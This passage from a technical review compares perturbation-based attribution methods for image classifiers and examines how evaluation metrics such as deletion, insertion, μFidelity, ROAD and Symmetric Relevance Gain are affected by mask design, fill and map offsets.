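On VGG16, the random map has a deletion score of 0.090, better than occlusion, RISE, Sobol and HSIC. Of the 13 perturbation methods in the full comparison, only PartitionSHAP and Wavelet Find-and-Refine beat the random map on this model. On ResNet-50, nine of the 13 beat it, but occlusion does not.

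A random map scatters the removed pixels across the whole photograph, damaging textures and outlines everywhere, so the classifier can fail long before any one piece of evidence is completely gone. A map that removes the goldfish first leaves the tank intact and may leave enough of the fish for the classifier to answer correctly.

A low deletion score is therefore weak evidence by itself, particularly on VGG16. The random map scores poorly on insertion and μFidelity, so good scores on all three measures are stronger evidence of faithfulness than a win on deletion alone. The random map's deletion score also makes the small deletion gap between occlusion and RISE on VGG16 even less informative.

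### Sobol and HSIC against RISE

Both of these methods do better than RISE on deletion and μFidelity for both networks, but clearly worse on insertion. On ResNet-50, for example, HSIC scores 0.109 to RISE's 0.130 on deletion and 0.448 to 0.382 on μFidelity, but 0.674 to 0.736 on insertion. HSIC also uses less than a fifth as many passes as RISE.

Sobol and HSIC ignore the sign of a region's effect, so the insertion test may restore harmful regions early. This probably doesn't fully explain their low insertion scores, because KernelSHAP keeps the sign and scores even lower, at 0.645 on ResNet-50 and 0.557 on VGG16. RISE's smooth map may help by restoring the photograph in large connected pieces, which a classifier can recognise more easily.

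The Sobol and HSIC scores are almost identical, differing by at most 0.022. HSIC needed 61% fewer passes, so it is the better choice if computation matters. Both hide hard-edged tiles, which shows that a method with hard edges can beat RISE on two of the three measures.

### Hierarchical methods at ordinary size

PartitionSHAP comes closest to avoiding the usual trade-off. On ResNet-50, its deletion score is about half of RISE's and its insertion score is almost the same. On VGG16, its deletion score is less than half of RISE's and its insertion score is slightly lower, at 0.659 against 0.675. Its μFidelity is higher than RISE's on both networks, though it used 5,000 passes.

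PartitionSHAP fills hidden regions with a blur, which may help its insertion score because the insertion test starts from a blurred photograph. The fill is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. When Danese and colleagues replaced the block averages in their own method with constant grey, deletion worsened by at most 0.006 and insertion by at most 0.015. The deletion gap between PartitionSHAP and RISE is about ten times as large as that 0.006 change.

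A hierarchical search can still produce a poor map. h-Shap does worse than the blob in the centre on all three measures and both networks. Its limit on computation assumes that a small region can contain enough evidence for the class, as a single tumour can in a tissue image. That assumption often fails for a photograph of a goldfish, because it may take more than a small part of the fish to identify it.

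Like PartitionSHAP, ShapBPT uses Owen values, but it builds its hierarchy from the content of the image. With 1,000 passes, it matches or beats RISE on deletion and μFidelity and does slightly worse on insertion. PartitionSHAP does better than ShapBPT on every measure, but it uses five times as many passes, so we can't tell from these scores which hierarchy is better.

Danese and colleagues tested this more directly with Wavelet Find-and-Refine, which normally skips its search at 224 pixels and relies on its regression. They forced the search on 100 other ImageNet photographs, followed it with 127 random masks, and compared the result with the usual 1,023 masks on ResNet-50. The search worsened deletion from 0.040 to 0.056. It also lowered insertion by between 0.033 and 0.068 and μFidelity by between 0.198 and 0.279 (95% intervals).

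The version with the search used only 306 passes on average, but the smaller budget explains only part of the loss. In the main set of photographs, cutting the random masks from 1,023 to 127 without adding a search lowered μFidelity by 0.069, from 0.537 to 0.468, which is much less than the loss with the search. The search probably causes the rest of the loss by ranking its small squares highest in the map, even when the evidence is a large object.

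The regression itself works well with few masks. With 127 masks, it had a μFidelity of 0.468 on ResNet-50 and 0.497 on VGG16, compared with 0.382 and 0.386 for RISE with thousands of masks. RISE had better insertion scores, 0.736 and 0.675 against 0.690 and 0.617. Danese and colleagues tuned two of their method's weights on ResNet-50, using other ImageNet photographs. This may have given it an advantage, although it did just as well on VGG16 without further tuning.

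### Changing one part of the pipeline

Each method in these tables has its own regions, fill, sampling and formula. Pihlgren and Främling instead tested over 300 combinations of these parts. They explained the top predictions of AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50 for the first photograph in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which took close to a billion forward passes. A limited check found no statistically significant difference between results on this sample and on the full validation set.

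The study divided each photograph into 49 square tiles or about 49 superpixels, hid these regions with soft-edged masks, and varied the sampling and the formula. The figures below give the Symmetric Relevance Gain in per cent, averaged over the networks, both kinds of region and both ways of building the map. Higher values are better.

| Which regions each mask hides | Passes | RISE formula | LIME formula |
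|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 at most | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| All but one | 50 at most | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Each with probability one-half | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| Each with probability one-half | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 |
| Each with probability one-half | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 |
| Very few or nearly all | 400 | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| Very few or nearly all | 4,000 or 8,000 | 17.8 | 18.2 |

With the RISE formula, thousands of random masks score 25.6, while hiding one region at a time scores 13.3. When both methods use about 50 passes, random masks lead by only 2.7 points. The rest of the 12.3-point advantage comes from additional masks, which one-at-a-time ablation can't use because it runs out of regions. An overlapping sliding window could use more passes, but Pihlgren and Främling didn't include one, so their result applies only to feature ablation.

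Increasing the number of random masks from 50 to 400 adds 6.9 points, while going from 400 to the full budget adds only 2.7, so 400 masks would be a reasonable compromise for many uses.

The kind of mask matters as much as the number. The last two rows use a scheme close to the default sampling in KernelSHAP, which starts with masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything. For 49 tiles, 2,452 masks hide at most two tiles or leave at most two visible, so even in a set of 8,000, every mask hides at most three tiles or leaves at most three visible. With 400 passes, this scheme scores below 50 random masks when both use the RISE formula.

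This may be because these masks rarely bring the classifier near the point where its answer changes. The goldfish may still be obvious with two tiles hidden and unrecognisable with only two visible. Random masks that hide about half the photograph fall between these extremes. Haddad and colleagues used a similar idea to choose their masking probability, picking the one whose scores varied most.

### What the title establishes

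Pihlgren and Främling claim in their title that segmentation and smoothing affect the quality of an explanation more than the choice of perturbation method does. The claim rests mainly on a second set of averages, which cover all the sampling schemes and budgets and so have lower absolute levels. "Average drop" is the original score minus the average score when the region is hidden.

| Regions and edges | Score given to | Average drop | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
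|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles, bilinear | whole region | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| Tiles, bilinear | each pixel | 16.3 | 16.5 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Tiles, Gaussian | whole region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Tiles, Gaussian | each pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Superpixels, Gaussian | whole region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Superpixels, Gaussian | each pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

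With the RISE formula and bilinear tiles, giving each pixel its own score raises the result from 15.9 to 17.6. Switching from tiles to superpixels as well raises it to 18.8. Both changes help under all four formulas. Both also help under a fifth formula, Contextual Importance and Utility, but Pihlgren and Främling ran it only with the two one-region schemes.

The word "more" in the title is less well supported. Replacing Gaussian tiles with superpixels adds between 1.0 and 2.9 points, depending on the formula and how the map is built. Within a row, the best and worst formulas differ by 0.9 to 1.4 points. With the RISE formula and separate pixel scores, superpixels add only 1.0 point, less than the 1.3-point spread between formulas on the same tiles. The published averages have no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how meaningful differences of this size are.

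The formula can also matter a lot when there are few passes. With 50 random masks, LIME scores 6.8 and RISE scores 16.0. LIME has to estimate 50 unknowns (49 effects and an intercept) from 50 equations, so even small irregularities in the classifier's scores can distort the fit. With 400 masks the problem disappears, and LIME scores higher than RISE.

Sampling has the largest effect. For the RISE formula, the best and worst combinations of sampling scheme and budget differ by 12.3 points, several times the effect of superpixels. The second table averages over all the sampling schemes, so it doesn't show whether superpixels would help as much with thousands of random masks.

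"Segmentation" here means the shape of the regions. Their number was always about 49, so the study doesn't show whether larger or smaller regions would be better. "Smoothing" refers only to how the scores are turned into a map, since every mask had soft edges.

How the metric handles ties probably explains little of the gain from scoring each pixel separately, and the smooth transitions in the map probably matter more. When a whole tile gets one score, its pixels are tied, and an arbitrary rule decides which are removed first. But each step of the test removes about 11% of the pixels, or five to six tiles, so few tiles are only partly removed at any step.

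Pihlgren and Främling also left out the random shifts that RISE applies to its masks, because formulas that score fixed regions can't use them. The original RISE can therefore locate evidence within a tile in a way their RISE pipelines cannot. Adding the shifts might narrow the gap between tiles and superpixels, since superpixels may do better partly because they avoid a fixed grid that cuts across objects.

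### Do finer grids help?

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) varied the size of the regions. They used MVTec AD, a set of product photographs with marked defects, resized to 256 pixels. Four networks classified each photograph as good or defective, and the researchers explained the results using RISE with grids of 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32. The table gives the deletion scores, where lower is better.

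| Network | 8 by 8 grid, 200 images | 16 by 16 grid, 50 images | 32 by 32 grid, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.839 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.939 |
| Swin-Tiny, a transformer | 0.709 | 0.855 | 0.795 |
| ViT-Tiny, a transformer | 0.656 | 0.989 | 0.914 |

The finest grid beat the coarsest on only one network, roughly matched it on another and did worse on the two transformers. Jia and colleagues conclude that the coarse grid alone doesn't explain RISE's poor deletion scores on these photographs. That seems right, because even the finest grid scored above 0.79 on every network.

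The evidence that finer grids don't help is weaker. The scores for the 8 by 8 grid come from 200 images and the others from 50, so some of the jump from 0.656 to 0.989 on ViT-Tiny may come from the change of images. Between the two grids tested on 50 images, the 32 by 32 grid did better than the 16 by 16 grid on all four networks. This result is tentative because the sample is small and only one trained copy of each network was tested.

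Jia and colleagues also used 4,000 masks in their main RISE tests and did not study how the number affects the result. If they used the same number for the finer grids, there were about 62 masks per cell in the 8 by 8 grid and fewer than 4 per cell in the 32 by 32 grid. As with the speckled maps for object detectors, sampling noise could therefore make a finer grid do worse even if it would give a better map with enough masks.

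The deletion test may also leave little room for improvement. With DenseNet121 and the 8 by 8 grid, RISE scored 0.938 on deletion and 0.937 on insertion, which here started from a blank image instead of a blurred one. The classifier's confidence must have been high through most of both tests, even when much of the image was blank, possibly because it treats blank areas as defects. Deletion scores still differed between methods, since Grad-CAM scored 0.671 with the same network.

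RISE did far better on a different industrial dataset of wafer maps, which are 64-pixel images that mark the faulty chips on a disc of silicon. Its deletion scores were between 0.091 and 0.130 on the same four types of network. It beat Grad-CAM on three of them, and on ViT-Tiny it beat Attention Rollout, which combines the transformer's attention weights into a map. On the product photographs, RISE won only on ViT-Tiny and lost to Grad-CAM on the other three networks.

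Cell size in pixels can't explain the difference, because cells are 8 pixels wide both in an 8 by 8 grid on a wafer map and in a 32 by 32 grid on a 256-pixel photograph. But filling with zeros matches the empty background of a wafer map, so hidden chips disappear, while on a product photograph it leaves a conspicuous blank patch.

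## Do the metrics favour one mask design?

Two maps can mark the same evidence and still get different scores, because the mask design also determines how many pixels share a value, how gradually the values change and where zero lies. Each of these properties can raise or lower a score.

### Tied pixels

A map made from 32×32-pixel tiles gives all 1,024 pixels in a tile the same value. On a 224×224-pixel photograph, deletion in steps of 1% removes about 502 pixels at a time, so a tile takes about two steps, and deletion needs a separate rule to order the pixels within it. A row-by-row order removes the top half of the tile first, while a random order removes pixels scattered across it, and the classifier may react differently to the two.

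A rough calculation bounds the effect of the order within a tile. Each tile takes up 1/49 of the deletion curve, so if the probability never rises, the order can shift that tile's drop only within this 1/49. With a total drop of 0.80, the area can change by at most 0.80/49, or about 0.016. This is small compared with the gap between the best and worst methods, but twice the 0.008 that separated occlusion from RISE on VGG16.

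Ties matter much more in the pointing game, which uses only the top pixel. Danese and colleagues choose among tied pixels at random, because a uniform map would score 1.000 if any tied pixel on the target counted as a hit. Random choice lowers the scores of coarse maps. With about 195 passes, occlusion can divide an image 8,192 pixels wide into 14 by 14 tiles, each 585 pixels wide. A target 64 pixels wide fills about 1.2% of a tile, so a map that picks the right tile every time would score only 0.012. Occlusion's score of 0.007 at this size is therefore weak evidence that it picked the wrong tiles.

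The original pointing game also accepts a peak up to 15 pixels outside the target. This mostly helps coarse or blurred maps, whose peaks often miss by a few pixels. The margin makes the accepted area about 7.5 times as large for a 16-pixel target, but only about 1.7 times as large for a 100-pixel one. It also shrinks relative to the image, from 6.7% of the width at 224 pixels to 0.2% at 8,192. Danese and colleagues dropped the margin for these reasons.

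### Compact holes and scattered holes

Deletion removes a compact area that grows outwards from the peak when the map is smooth, but scattered pixels when the map is fine or noisy. Removing scattered pixels can lower a classifier's score long before the evidence is gone. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) separates the drop caused by losing the information in the removed pixels from the drop caused by the isolation of those pixels, which makes the image unlike the training data.

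ROAD reduces the second effect by filling removed pixels from their neighbours, which largely erases scattered holes. Danese and colleagues found that leaving the Haar wavelets out of their regression improved deletion by 0.012 on ResNet-50 and 0.005 on VGG16, but improved ROAD by only 0.001 on each. Leaving out the averages, which are the blurred part of the map, improved deletion by 0.003 on both networks but worsened ROAD by 0.020 on ResNet-50 and 0.011 on VGG16. Some of the apparent gains on deletion therefore seem to come from the shape of the holes.

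ROAD may err in the other direction, by underrating fine maps. If a fine map marks every second pixel of the fish's eye, filling in those pixels from the remaining ones largely restores the eye, even though the map marked the correct region.

Another remedy is to remove blocks instead of single pixels, a variant that *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) calls Region Perturbation. If the blocks are the same for every map, the holes all have the same shape. But the chosen block size can suit one mask grid better than another.

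μFidelity has the same problem, because it hides sets of patches. As a simplified case, suppose it hid one 32-pixel tile at a time and used the same fill and class score as occlusion. The test would repeat occlusion's own measurements, so the correlation would be a perfect 1. With 16-pixel patches, the four patches in a tile would all have the same attribution even if only one contained the evidence, and the correlation would fall. The map is identical in both cases.

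Danese and colleagues test each map on 200 random sets of patches, so no method exactly repeats the test. Regression methods come closest to repeating it, because they fit patch effects whose sums predict the classifier's score. This may help explain why Wavelet Find-and-Refine scores highest on μFidelity, although LIME and KernelSHAP also use regression and score much lower.

### Why RISE has almost no energy share

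RISE's results on VisA seem contradictory. Its AUROC is 0.923, so it nearly always ranks pixels on the defect above those nearby. Yet only 2.1% of its positive attribution falls in the defect's box, compared with 1.9% for a random map. Its score on the grids of four photographs, 28.0%, is also near chance.

The cause is the constant offset, the mean score that RISE adds to every pixel. In the additive goldfish example, the offset is 0.40. The fish's box covers 9.2% of the photograph, where the map exceeds the offset by about 0.06 on average and 0.08 at the centre. Summed over all 50,176 pixels, the offset comes to about 20,000 and the signal from the fish to about 535. The box therefore receives about 10.3% of the attribution, barely more than its share of the area. Subtracting 0.40 from every pixel would raise this to about 53% without changing how the pixels rank. The other 47% is blur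 that spills over the edge of the box.

Danese and colleagues checked for this by setting all but the highest-ranked pixels in each map to zero. These are the resulting energy shares on VisA.

| Method | Whole map | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.021 | 0.122 | 0.405 | 0.585 |
| LIME | 0.056 | 0.092 | 0.257 | 0.413 |
| Occlusion | 0.237 | 0.238 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.377 | 0.384 | 0.448 | 0.514 |
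| h-Shap | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.428 | 0.428 |
| Wavelet Find-and-Refine | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.658 |
| Random map | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

RISE moves from twelfth to second among the 13 perturbation methods. Occlusion barely changes because it subtracts each score from the original score, so irrelevant regions already have values near zero.

The cut-off also affects the result. A box that covers 1.9% of an image can contain at most 19% of the top tenth of the image's pixels. In a RISE map, the offset probably makes the values in that tenth almost equal, so the share of energy inside the box could not rise far above 0.19 even with a perfect ranking.

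Wavelet Find-and-Refine gives negative values to every pixel that its search did not resolve, which could raise its energy share because that metric ignores negative values. Danese and colleagues tested a version that keeps the regression's own signs for those pixels but ranks the pixels in the same order. Its energy share on VisA was 0.620, compared with 0.648 for the original, so assigning negative values explains little of the method's lead.

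h-Shap has the opposite profile to RISE. Its energy share on VisA is the second highest of the 13, but its AUROC of 0.652 is the lowest, below even the 0.688 of the blob in the centre. Its energy share hardly changes with the cut-off, which suggests that its positive attribution is already confined to a small area. Suppose a map marks exactly half of a defect and leaves everything else at zero. Its energy share is 1, but the other half of the defect ties with the background. AUROC counts a tie as half a win, so the map scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A smooth map that covers the whole defect and spills over its edges could easily have a higher AUROC and a much lower energy share.

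An offset can also inflate a stability score. Jia and colleagues measure stability as the cosine similarity between the map of an image and the maps of slightly rotated, shifted or noisy copies. In the additive example, two RISE maps with the fish in completely different places would have a similarity above 0.99, because both maps consist mostly of offset. Rescaling each map so that its lowest value is zero would avoid this. Jia and colleagues also warn that a map may be stable because it is insensitive to the details that drive the prediction.

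### Small evidence in large images

Deletion in equal steps cannot measure how well a map ranks evidence much smaller than one step. A 64×64-pixel defect in an 8,192×8,192-pixel image covers 4,096 of about 67 million pixels, or 0.006%, while a 1% step removes about 671,000. The first step removes the whole defect whether a map ranks it first or ranks 600,000 background pixels above it, so the two maps get nearly the same score.

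Danese and colleagues instead space the steps logarithmically, starting at 1/262,144 of the image, which is 256 pixels at this size. Each doubling of the removed area then counts equally, and it takes 18 doublings to go from the first step to the whole image. Suppose the classifier's score, rescaled to run from 1 to 0, stays at 1 until the whole defect is gone and then drops to 0. With the better map, the defect is gone after four doublings, so the map scores 4/18, or 0.22. The other map needs about 11 doublings and scores 0.62.

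Half of the total weight now falls on the first 0.2% of pixels. This weighting suits a small defect but not a goldfish that fills 9% of a photograph. It also favours maps with sharp, accurate peaks.

The measure can also be sensitive to the resolution of the saved map. When Danese and colleagues stored RISE maps at a width of 256 to 330 pixels instead of full size, the log-scale deletion score on Real-IAD changed by 0.16. That change is larger than the 0.056 gap between RISE and their own method on that dataset, so they left out the scores of methods whose smooth maps they had stored this way.

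### The fill used in scoring

A deletion test must fill the pixels it removes, and a method may do better when the test uses the same fill as its masks. The coarse-to-fine search by Danese and colleagues shows this on VisA. The version that masks with grey did better by 0.042 on log-scale deletion with a grey fill. With a blurred fill, the version that masks with block averages did better by 0.024 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.044), and on ROAD it did better by 0.033.

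According to Pihlgren and Främling, deletion and insertion rank explanations inconsistently when the fill for hidden pixels changes. The fill might be a random colour, the mean colour or inpainting, which reconstructs the hidden area from its surroundings. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff addressed this in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024) with Symmetric Relevance Gain, the metric used above. It subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the curve produced by removing the least influential pixels first.

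Suppose the two areas for the goldfish are 0.50 and 0.25, so the gain is 0.25. If a harsher fill lowered both curves by 0.10, the deletion score would appear to improve from 0.25 to 0.15, but the gain would still be 0.25. A random map has an expected gain of zero, since neither end of its ranking is more important than the other. It therefore can't outscore real methods just because the classifier is easily disrupted, which is how it outscored 11 of the 13 on VGG16's deletion test.

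Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score works only if both curves use the same fill. In the 2026 comparison, the random map would score 0.352 − 0.152 = 0.200 on ResNet-50, because insertion starts from a blurred photograph that already helps the classifier.

Pihlgren and Främling describe the gain as more reliable than either of its parts and say that it removes some of the effects of unnatural images. The evidence for this comes from Blücher and colleagues. Pihlgren and Främling's own results cannot confirm it because they scored their maps with a single fill, the mean colour of each image. The subtraction doesn't help if a fill lowers one curve much more than the other.

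Jia and colleagues found that the fill had a much larger effect in their tests on wafer maps. They explained ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout and three other networks with Grad-CAM, then scored the explanations by deletion (lower is better) on 198 images with two fills.

| Network and method | Zero fill | Blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
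| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

With the blur fill, the two convolutional networks overtake the two transformers. Jia and colleagues call this a reversal of the order of the model families, although the order within each pair stays the same. The test used one trained copy of each network, and the gap of 0.007 between the two transformers under blur is too small to mean much.

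Attention Rollout marks small, separate spots, which helps explain the change. A zero fill removes the faulty chips in those spots completely. A blur replaces each chip with a mixture of its neighbours, and in a compact cluster many of those neighbours are faulty too, so the classifier can still recognise the pattern. A blur fill could also penalise any other map with small, sharp peaks, including one made from fine masks, though this test did not include perturbation methods.

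### The case for deletion and insertion

Jia and colleagues argue that zero is the right fill for wafer maps because it removes a chip, while a blur may preserve the defect. They do not reject deletion, but they argue that a faithfulness score applies to a particular combination of model, explanation method and fill, so researchers should report all three.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that calls the test pixel-flipping, uses simple inpainting to avoid adding visual artefacts. It also examines the shape of the curve as well as its area. On VGG16 and ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients caused by far the fastest initial fall, but the curve then levelled off. The area alone would not have shown this difference. The review associates the pattern with adversarial examples and notes that occlusion did not produce adversarial examples. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation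 Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) still uses the area, taking a smaller one to mean that an explanation was better at finding the relevant features.

Unlike localisation metrics, deletion and insertion also test the classifier. On the MVTec AD product photographs, ViT-Tiny's attention maps overlapped the marked defects better than the other networks' Grad-CAM maps did. The overlap, measured as shared area divided by combined area, was 0.244, against 0.102 to 0.141 for the others. But ViT-Tiny had the worst deletion score of the four networks, 0.770. That score may be misleading because the blank fill suits these photographs badly, though the overlap can't show whether the classifier used the defect at all. Danese and colleagues report both kinds of metric because they consider neither sufficient alone.

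### Do smoother maps help people?

Pihlgren and Främling cite evidence that attribution maps help people and AI perform better together on some tasks. But they say few studies have checked whether automatic scores predict usefulness. They also doubt that these scores can compare different types of map, because people probably read large regions, heatmaps and outlined edges in different ways.

A smooth map can also look more informative than it is. When Jia and colleagues laid Grad-CAM maps for ResNet18 over the wafers, the maps seemed to differ between types of defect. Without the wafer underneath, nearly the same blob appeared in the upper-left corner every time, so the variation had come mostly from the wafer showing through. The rank correlation between these maps and the positions of the faulty chips averaged only 0.037, compared with 0.318 for ViT-Tiny's sparser maps. A smooth perturbation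 map laid over a photograph could mislead in the same way, because the photograph supplies sharp detail that the map lacks.

Pihlgren and Främling, Danese and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues all relied on automatic metrics, so their results cannot show whether a smooth map helps people understand the model or is only more pleasant to look at. A direct test would show people the same attribution scores as either hard tiles or a smooth map, then ask them to predict how the classifier will respond when part of the picture is hidden.
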